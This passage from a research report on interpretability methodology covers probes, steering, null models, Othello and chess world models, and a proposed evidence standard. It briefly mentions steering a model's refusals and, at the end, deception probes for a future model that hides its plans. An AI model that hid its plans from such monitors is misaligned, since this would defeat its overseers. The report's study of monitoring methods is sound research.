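There is good evidence that Llama uses these features. Using probes trained only on ordinary sums, the researchers could steer its answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, although they had to make the features ten times as strong as normal. They also found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feedforward network, that write to these features. Switching off these neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others in that network lowered it only to 86%,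 so the larger drop isn't just general damage. The researchers don't explain how Llama converts 14 into February, and the circle may have a role in that step.

### Counting characters and moving objects

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. Its activations represent the running character count on a curve, and attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this with causal interventions, and found character sequences that act like visual illusions by disrupting the count. A static vector could contain the length of its own token, but not the running count, which depends on every token since the last line break.

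A model may use such a structure only for some inputs. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) deleted the three-dimensional subspace containing a helix of character counts from a model's activations. This had little effect within the usual range of line widths, but errors grew as the lines got wider.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found a three-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.2 for the positions of objects in described scenes. Moving objects within this subspace always changed the model's answers to match for "above", "below" and "left", but did so only 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". The results for "above" and "below" are the most informative, because a general preference for one of those answers would have raised one score and lowered the other. A preference for "in front" over "behind" could explain the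 gap between those two scores.

These success rates don't rule out a simpler mechanism, in which the edit makes the word *below* more likely without changing where the model represents the objects. Asking a question with a different kind of answer, such as which object would get wet first in the rain, would help distinguish the two mechanisms. Shifts of the same size in random directions would show how often the answer changes regardless of the direction of the edit.

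In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on spatial representations in two language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. This affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that needs geographic information. The result is some evidence that the models use these representations, but it is weaker evidence than a change in a predicted direction, because almost any disturbance can make a model worse. A stronger test would change the model's representation of Lyon to place it in Norway, then check whether the model names Oslo as a nearby city.

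### Board games

The clearest cases come from small transformers trained on board games. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "C5, C6, D6". In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. The model was not given the rules or any description of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

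Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of tiles the probes got wrong at each network's best layer. Guessing "empty" for every tile gets 47% wrong.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

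The random network beats guessing because it preserves information about which moves have occurred, and that is enough to tell which tiles have discs. Training seems to add only 6 points with a linear probe, but it adds 24 with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe can't account for the whole result by itself, since the same kind of probe fails on the random network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been looking for the wrong property. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. A small excess over a random network can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. (Their own random-network baseline was right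 only about 35% of the time, worse than always guessing "empty", so the earlier one is a fairer comparison.)

Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one tile, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that can't occur in a legal game, it was 0.06 compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding one direction for each tile. These comparisons didn't include random edits of the same size, but a random edit is very unlikely to produce the exact set of legal moves for a new board.

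*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) did the same for chess, using 16 million games played by people. A linear probe identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy in the larger of two trained models and about 75% in random networks. Karvonen then edited the activations to delete a piece that the model was about to move. Only 41% of the unedited model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the model kept trying to move it. After the edit, 92% were legal.

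The edit did more than discourage the model from moving that piece, though that alone could have raised this score. The unedited model almost never makes an illegal move, but only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the real board, where the piece was still present. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore have been legal only if the piece was gone, for example because they went to its square.

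### Why word associations can't explain the board

Word associations can place *December* near *January* because the relation between the two months is the same in every text. By contrast, a board's state changes with every move, and the same move leads to different boards in different games.

In Othello, tile D5 starts with a white disc. If the game begins C5, C6, D6, the first move flips that disc to black, the second flips it back to white and the third makes it black again. Nobody played on D5, and Othello-GPT has no token for it because the four central tiles are full from the start. A probe could use an average of fixed vectors for the three moves to detect which tiles have been played and which colours are common there, but it couldn't track the flips. The successful edits to impossible boards are also hard to explain by association, since no such board occurred in the training games.

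By contrast, the layout of the board is the same in every game, so C5 is always next to C6. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, learned the layout and learned features similar to one another's. It calls this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work had found. But vectors learned from which moves occur near each other might also contain the layout, so word2vec trained on the same lists of moves would be a sensible baseline for the layout result.

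The same caution applies to estimates of a player's skill. Karvonen's probe told strong players from weak ones 90.5% of the time, but a probe on a random network reached 69%, perhaps because strong players choose different openings. Adding the skill direction to the larger model raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started from 20 random moves. This rise is better evidence that the model uses the direction than the fall in win rate when Karvonen subtracted it, because a random disturbance can easily make a model play worse but will rarely improve its play.

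Even in Othello, the model seems to use shortcuts alongside the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. It probably has shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty tiles are legal moves. But editing the model's representation of the board changed its predictions correctly even late in the game, which suggests that it still uses the board then.

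### Causal methods need null models too

Editing an activation is stronger evidence than reading it, but a flexible enough editing method can succeed on a network that computes nothing useful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) for methods related to the one used on Llama's representations of months. These methods compare a network with a proposed algorithm by changing one of the algorithm's intermediate values, making the corresponding change in the network, and counting how often the two give the same answer.

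In one of their tasks, the prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends partway through a sentence about Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. To find this value in the network, the researcher trains an alignment map, which transforms each activation into new variables. The researcher swaps some of these variables between two inputs and transforms the result back.

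Sutter and colleagues replaced the usual linear alignment map with a reversible neural network, which reached 100% agreement on Pythia models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the agreement can't show that they implement the algorithm.

They also proved that for any network that solves a task, and any algorithm for that task whose steps fit into the network's layers, some alignment map gives perfect agreement. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every possible output has some activation that leads to it. A powerful map can then recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself and produce an activation that makes the network give the right answer. The network therefore only has to store the input and produce the output.

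Two of their results suggest how to limit the problem. Linear maps reached near-perfect agreement only on a fully trained model, and during the model's training their success roughly followed its accuracy. They sometimes exceeded that accuracy, though, so even a linear map may learn part of the answer. The learned nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't occurred in training. Running the method on a random network and testing it on new items would therefore catch much of this problem.

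The study of months does well by these standards. Its maps are linear and use at most 16 directions, and results transferred between ordinary addition and questions about months. A map that had only memorized answers about months would not be expected to make Llama output 14 in an addition prompt.

### One network, thousands of explanations

Even if a network does compute something, experiments may not show which algorithm it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for each of the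 two cases where only one input is true.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits (parts of the network) that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also did the reverse, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

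The problem got worse in larger networks. With five neurons per hidden layer instead of two, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic functions at once, up to about four. This suggests that richer tasks allow fewer explanations, but Méloux and colleagues note that nobody has shown the problem disappears in LLMs.

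A good test therefore uses cases where the competing algorithms should behave differently. If Llama had rotated a circle of months, results of 9 and 21 should have had the same effect when copied into an addition prompt, because both are September. They didn't, which counts against rotation whatever other explanations remain.

### What to compare a steering direction with

Adding any large vector to a model's activations can change its output, so a steering experiment needs random vectors of the same length for comparison. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusals by rotating activations within a chosen plane. Rotating them within a plane made of two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models, so in those models the chosen plane's effect does not come only from disturbing the activations.

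But this is an easy test to pass. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√d with any given direction, or about 0.016 for an activation with 4,096 entries. A random direction is therefore nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents. Outperforming random directions shows that a direction matters to the model, but not that it has the meaning its label suggests. In the pain study, for example, the sadness direction also outperformed random ones.

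*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) shows how a direction can outperform random ones partly for the wrong reason. The study compared steering vectors with random vectors of equal length, using several formats for the same answers. In three formats, the steering vectors had a much larger effect, with standardized averages between 4.7 and 5.5. When the answers were reversed, the average effect was zero. The vectors probably encoded both an answer's content and its original label, which cancelled out when the answers were reversed.

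A direction taken from static word vectors would be a more demanding comparison. To build one for pain, a researcher could compute the difference of means from GloVe vectors and call it g. The ridge regression used for residualizing already gives a matrix M that predicts activations from static vectors, so gM is a direction in the LLM's own space. The researcher can split the original steering direction v into the part along s = gM and the rest:

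v = [(v·s)/(s·s)]s + r.

Steering with v, s and r, all scaled to the same length, would show which part produces the effect. If s works as well as v, word associations are enough to find a direction that changes the behaviour. If r works and s doesn't, the effect depends on something the static vectors lack.

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) comes close to this idea, although instead of GloVe it uses the LLM's own unembeddings, which score each possible next token. The method learns a matrix W and replaces each token's vector e with e + εWe, where ε sets the strength. For a final activation h, the token's score changes from h·e to

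h·(e + εWe) = (h + εWᵀh)·e.

This is the same as steering the activation after the last layer, when only the choice of token remains, and it was enough to change the style of the text. So if steering at a middle layer changes only the style, that is weak evidence that the direction takes part in any earlier computation. The method isn't purely static, because the added vector Wᵀh depends on the context. Adding a constant vector b would be simpler still, since it changes each token's score by b·e regardless of context.

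If a static direction steers the model as well as the original, it may work only by making certain words more likely. But the model may also use that direction in its own processing, as GPT-2 Medium seems to do when it names Warsaw as Poland's capital. To help tell these apart, researchers could remove the direction at a middle layer and check whether the model's answers get worse than when they remove other directions of similar strength.

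## What evidence should a claim of learned computation have to meet?

A learned computation has to combine the words of the input, result from training and affect the output. One experiment rarely tests all three.

### Rules that researchers have proposed

Barenholtz makes the simplest proposal, which is that anyone who reports a decoding result should also run static embeddings on the same items and state the size and kind of the LLM's advantage. The LLM might only sort items more finely, as richer word associations would allow, or it might have a different type of structure. To find out which, Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date differs from what the words imply, such as a story about a Norwegian fishing village called Nairobi.

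*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers first state what behaviour they want to explain, on which inputs and with what type of explanation. They should then test the explanation against null models and report its remaining error, its uncertainty and any alternatives not ruled out. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

Heap and colleagues call for routine comparisons with randomized networks and for better measures of how abstract a feature is. Korznikov and colleagues give a protocol for testing new types of SAE. The researcher trains the three partly frozen baselines on the same data and scores them on the same metrics, using several random seeds. The researcher should then look at the gaps on each metric separately, without combining them into one pass or fail.

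| Proposal | Null model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Barenholtz | Static embeddings | Random-weights networks and tests of use |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Mainly random networks and shuffled data | Word vectors from outside the model |
| Heap and colleagues | Random-weights networks | Tests of use, and an established measure of abstractness |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Partly frozen SAEs | A null model for the LLM itself |

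All four proposals treat a high score as weak evidence until the same analysis has been run on a system that lacks the claimed property. They also agree that equal scores on the two systems prove little, and none concludes from them that the LLM has no structure of its own.

A claim should be worded to match its evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A go with B?), followed by intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. If a probe on one layer predicts when a model will refuse a request, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes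 refusal. If an edit changes how often the model refuses, they may report that effect for the prompts they tested, but not claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues applied this to 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. That share depends on how they ranked verbs. For example, they put "encodes" on the top rung, though many researchers probably use it to mean only that a probe works. They present the result as a sign of unsettled vocabulary, not of unreliable findings.

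### Five claims and their tests

The standard below is this report's own synthesis of these proposals, and nobody has tried it as a whole. It separates five claims that papers often treat as one.

| Claim | Null model | Test | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Shuffled labels, within groups where possible | A probe predicts the property on held-out items | "A probe can read X from this layer" |
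| More than word associations | Bag of words, averaged static vectors and layer 0 | The LLM scores higher on the same items, by a stated amount | "The activations predict X better than these baselines do" |
| Due to training | Random-weights networks, including ones that keep the trained word vectors | The trained network beats at least 20 of them, by a stated amount | "Training made X easier to read" |
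| Contextual | Any average of fixed word vectors | The probe separates texts that have the same words but different meanings, including texts from groups left out of its training | "The activations reflect how the words combine" |
| Used | Edits of the same size in random and related directions | An edit changes the model's answers in the predicted way, more than the control edits do | "The model uses this information in this task" |

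Evidence for a claim of learned computation must show that the same information is due to training, depends on context and is used by the model. The random networks should therefore also be run on the texts that test for context. Otherwise a hybrid of trained word vectors and random layers could pass the tests for training and context without any learned computation in its layers.

The requirements don't include showing "more than word associations" because comparisons with shallow models can mislead in both directions. An LLM can outperform GloVe just by encoding more associations, and it can score no better than a word-count model even when it tracks more than associations. The comparison only limits what decoding alone can show.

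Comparing texts that contain the same words in a different order is the most direct test of context, but a probe could still learn a trick that works only for one sentence pattern. Holding out whole groups of texts when training the probe helps catch this. Place names alone have no sentence to rearrange, so the best substitute is to hold out continents or countries. This is weaker evidence because it tests whether the layout extends to new regions, not whether the model combined words.

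### What counts as use

To define use, *Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a quantity readable if a probe can decode it, and causal only if an edit along the probe's direction changes the model's answers by more than matched null edits do. Its rules, fixed in advance, also allow the verdict "indeterminate". That option is sensible for any of the five claims, because an interval that includes both zero and a large effect is neither a pass nor a fail.

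*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) adds a positive control, meaning an edit that should work if the method works. Without one, a failed edit might only show that the researcher edited the wrong layer. The paper also recommends comparing two effects directly, by estimating their ratio and its uncertainty. If steering with a pain direction has a significant effect and steering with a fear direction doesn't, the two effects could still be nearly the same size.

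Edits should add the property as well as remove it, because removal alone can miss a component that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which components A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B is still 1. A researcher who only tried deletions would conclude that the network doesn't use A. But when the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1.

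A network with random weights can't serve as the main control here. Heap and colleagues note that one standard SAE score, based on how well the model still predicts text, is meaningless for a random network because such a network predicts text very poorly to begin with. Researchers have to make the control edits in the trained model. If the editing method is flexible enough to solve the task itself, they also need to run it on a random network, for the reasons given in the previous section.

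Passing all five tests would support the claim that the model uses this information, but it wouldn't rule out that the model has other ways of reaching the same answer.

### A worked example: is the lamp on?

Suppose researchers report that an LLM represents whether a lamp is on at the end of a story. The numbers here are invented. The researchers have 2,000 short stories, half of which end with the lamp on, and they train a probe on 1,600 of them. They also write pairs of stories with the same words in a different order, so that in one Ana turns the lamp off and then on, and in the other she turns it on and then off. Both stories in a pair end with the same sentence, so the last words don't show whether the lamp is on. The researchers train a new probe for every system on 400 of these pairs and test it on 200 others.

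| Claim | LLM | Null models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | AUC 0.95 on 400 new stories | 0.43 to 0.57 with shuffled labels | Pass |
| More than word associations | AUC 0.95 | Word counts 0.78, GloVe 0.84, layer 0 0.85 | Pass |
| Due to training | AUC 0.95; 91% of pairs in the right order | 20 random networks: AUC 0.80 to 0.84; 49% to 60% of pairs | Pass |
| Contextual | 91% of pairs; 84% in a left-out group | Averaged word vectors: a tie on every pair | Pass |
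| Used | An edit makes 11% of answers "no" | 20 random directions: 5% to 13%; a related direction: 10% | Fail |

GloVe does well on the ordinary stories because they contain clues such as *dark* and *reading*. The LLM's AUC is 0.95 and layer 0's is 0.85, so the excess is 0.10. If the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.13, the advantage is real, but it could still come from richer associations.

None of the 20 random networks reaches the LLM's score on the stories or on the pairs. The formula given earlier therefore gives p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048 for each. The random networks keep the trained word vectors, so the gap of 31 points or more on the pairs comes from what the layers learned.

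The researchers leave every story about a power cut out of the probe's training, then test the probe on pairs in which the power fails and then comes back, or comes back and then fails. The probe still gets 84% of these right, so it hasn't just learned a rule about the words *on* and *off*.

To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, the researchers take stories in which the lamp is on, shift the activation at the end of each story along that direction until the probe classifies the lamp as off, and ask whether Ana can see the page. The edit raises the share of "no" answers from 4% to 11%. But six of the 20 random control directions raise it at least as much, so p = 7/21 ≈ 0.33, and a control direction for whether a *radio* is on raises it to 10%. The reverse edit, from off to on, also does no better than its controls.

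As a positive control, the researchers copy the whole activation from the other story in the pair, and the model then answers "no" 88% of the time. The activation at that layer and position affects the answer, so the edit failed because of its direction, not its location.

The researchers can claim that training made the lamp's state readable from the activations, and that this information depends on the order of events. They can't yet claim that the model computes the lamp's state and uses it, or that it doesn't. They could use the training pairs to search for a better direction, then test it on new pairs. If edits using that direction produced "no" 70% of the time and the controls stayed below 15%, the claim of learned computation would stand for this task.

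Findings in large models can pass a probing test but fail a steering test. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether Gemma treats a settled win or loss differently from one that exists only on paper, a distinction that affects how people gamble. A probe found a direction that distinguished the two, even on prompts unlike those used to find it, but steering along that direction didn't reliably change how much risk the model took. The study doesn't establish whether steering fails only when the model answers in numbers.

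*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) is a cleaner case because the correct algorithm is known. Probes on small transformers that process nested brackets could decode how deeply the brackets are nested, how far apart they are in the nesting, and which open bracket has to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that has to close next ruined it. The comparison isn't perfectly matched because these are different kinds of edit, but it shows that probes can decode information a network hardly needs.

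### Cost and exploratory work

The most common practical objection to these tests is that they take too much effort, but for most of them this objection is weak. Static embeddings need no access to the LLM, and Barenholtz has released code that runs the baseline on any labelled set of texts. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probed LLMs for information about who wrote a text, ran four such baselines alongside its probes: counts of letter strings, counts of words and word pairs, 14 simple statistics such as sentence length, and averaged input embeddings.

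*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that random networks need no training and that researchers can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty. Some of its suggested controls cost almost nothing, such as randomizing a single block of layers or rotating the activations. (Rotation doesn't suit every claim. It leaves the score of a ridge probe unchanged, so it can only test claims about individual neurons.)

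SAEs take more compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one GPU, so three baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 GPU-hours. That is a small burden for a company but a significant one for a student. The standard stays the same, because a study without enough compute for a test can make the weaker claim.

Exploratory work is a better reason for leniency. Researchers often notice a pattern before they know what to test, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want guidelines to be minimal and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. To show why some shared rules would help, they describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in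 a neural network. A third study showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare.

The standard can accommodate this by changing when the tests happen. An exploratory paper can report that a property is decodable and stop there, but it can't choose the best of many layers and directions and then confirm the choice on the same data. Patil and colleagues show how to move from exploration to confirmation. They noticed that their networks encoded the terms of the equations the networks solved, wrote down five predictions, and only then trained networks on three new equations. All five predictions held. For one diffusion term, the probe's R² was 0.99, compared with 0.15 for the null networks.

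### Baselines that are too strong or too different

A strong baseline could hide real structure in an LLM's activations. The LLM computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about a property than the text does, and a powerful enough classifier reading the text could match any probe. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original but is far less useful because someone has to decrypt it first. The relevant measure is therefore how easily a simple probe can extract the information.

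A text classifier that itself uses context, such as a second LLM, is therefore not a null model for contextual computation.

Subtracting even a suitable baseline's score can understate what a layer adds, and conditional probing corrects for this. When Hewitt and colleagues tested for the grammatical relation between words, ELMo's second layer added 0.81 bits over layer 0 by simple subtraction and 0.87 by conditional probing. When the activations and the baseline might hold different information, researchers should therefore report the conditional score as well as the difference.

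Static vectors are also trained on different text from the LLM, which can make them too weak a baseline. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effects of corpus, training objective, architecture and vector length, and the star maps described earlier show that the wrong corpus can be badly misleading. Researchers should name the corpus, try more than one set of vectors and include the LLM's own layer 0. Where the LLM's training text is public, they can train static vectors on it.

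But this problem affects only the claim "more than word associations". Averaged static vectors would not distinguish Ana's two stories, however much extra text was used.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't read the activations of the strongest commercial models, so they can't check whether a property is decodable, contextual or used in those models. They can still run the word-based baselines if the company releases its texts and labels, which Sofroniew and colleagues didn't do for their emotion stories.

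Claims about closed models should meet the same standard, since the company that owns the model has everything it needs to run the tests, including the architecture for a random-weights copy. These claims also require more disclosure. The company should publish the test items and the probe's score on each one, so that outsiders can calculate how far the probe beats any baseline they choose. It should also report the results of the random-network and editing controls, which nobody else can run. Replicating the finding on an open model is useful, but it supports a claim only about that model.

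### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers would not require most of this evidence. Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for an important goal and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. If a probe catches harmful requests, it may not matter whether it detects a learned computation or only the presence of certain words.

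Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which is sympathetic to the practical view, adds that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce false positives if it has no null model.

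The practical view is right about claims of usefulness. A developer who claims only that a detector catches 90% of harmful requests on last month's traffic needs good test data, not evidence of learned computation. A comparison with word counts is still useful, since a detector that needs less compute may do as well. Testing the detector on new kinds of text can also reveal many failures, even without a theory of what information it uses.

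Developers may rely on a deception probe in situations they can't test in advance, such as with a future model that has a reason to hide its plans. They are then trusting that the probe will keep working because it detects something the model needs for deception. That is a claim about what the model uses, and it needs evidence beyond the probe's past accuracy.
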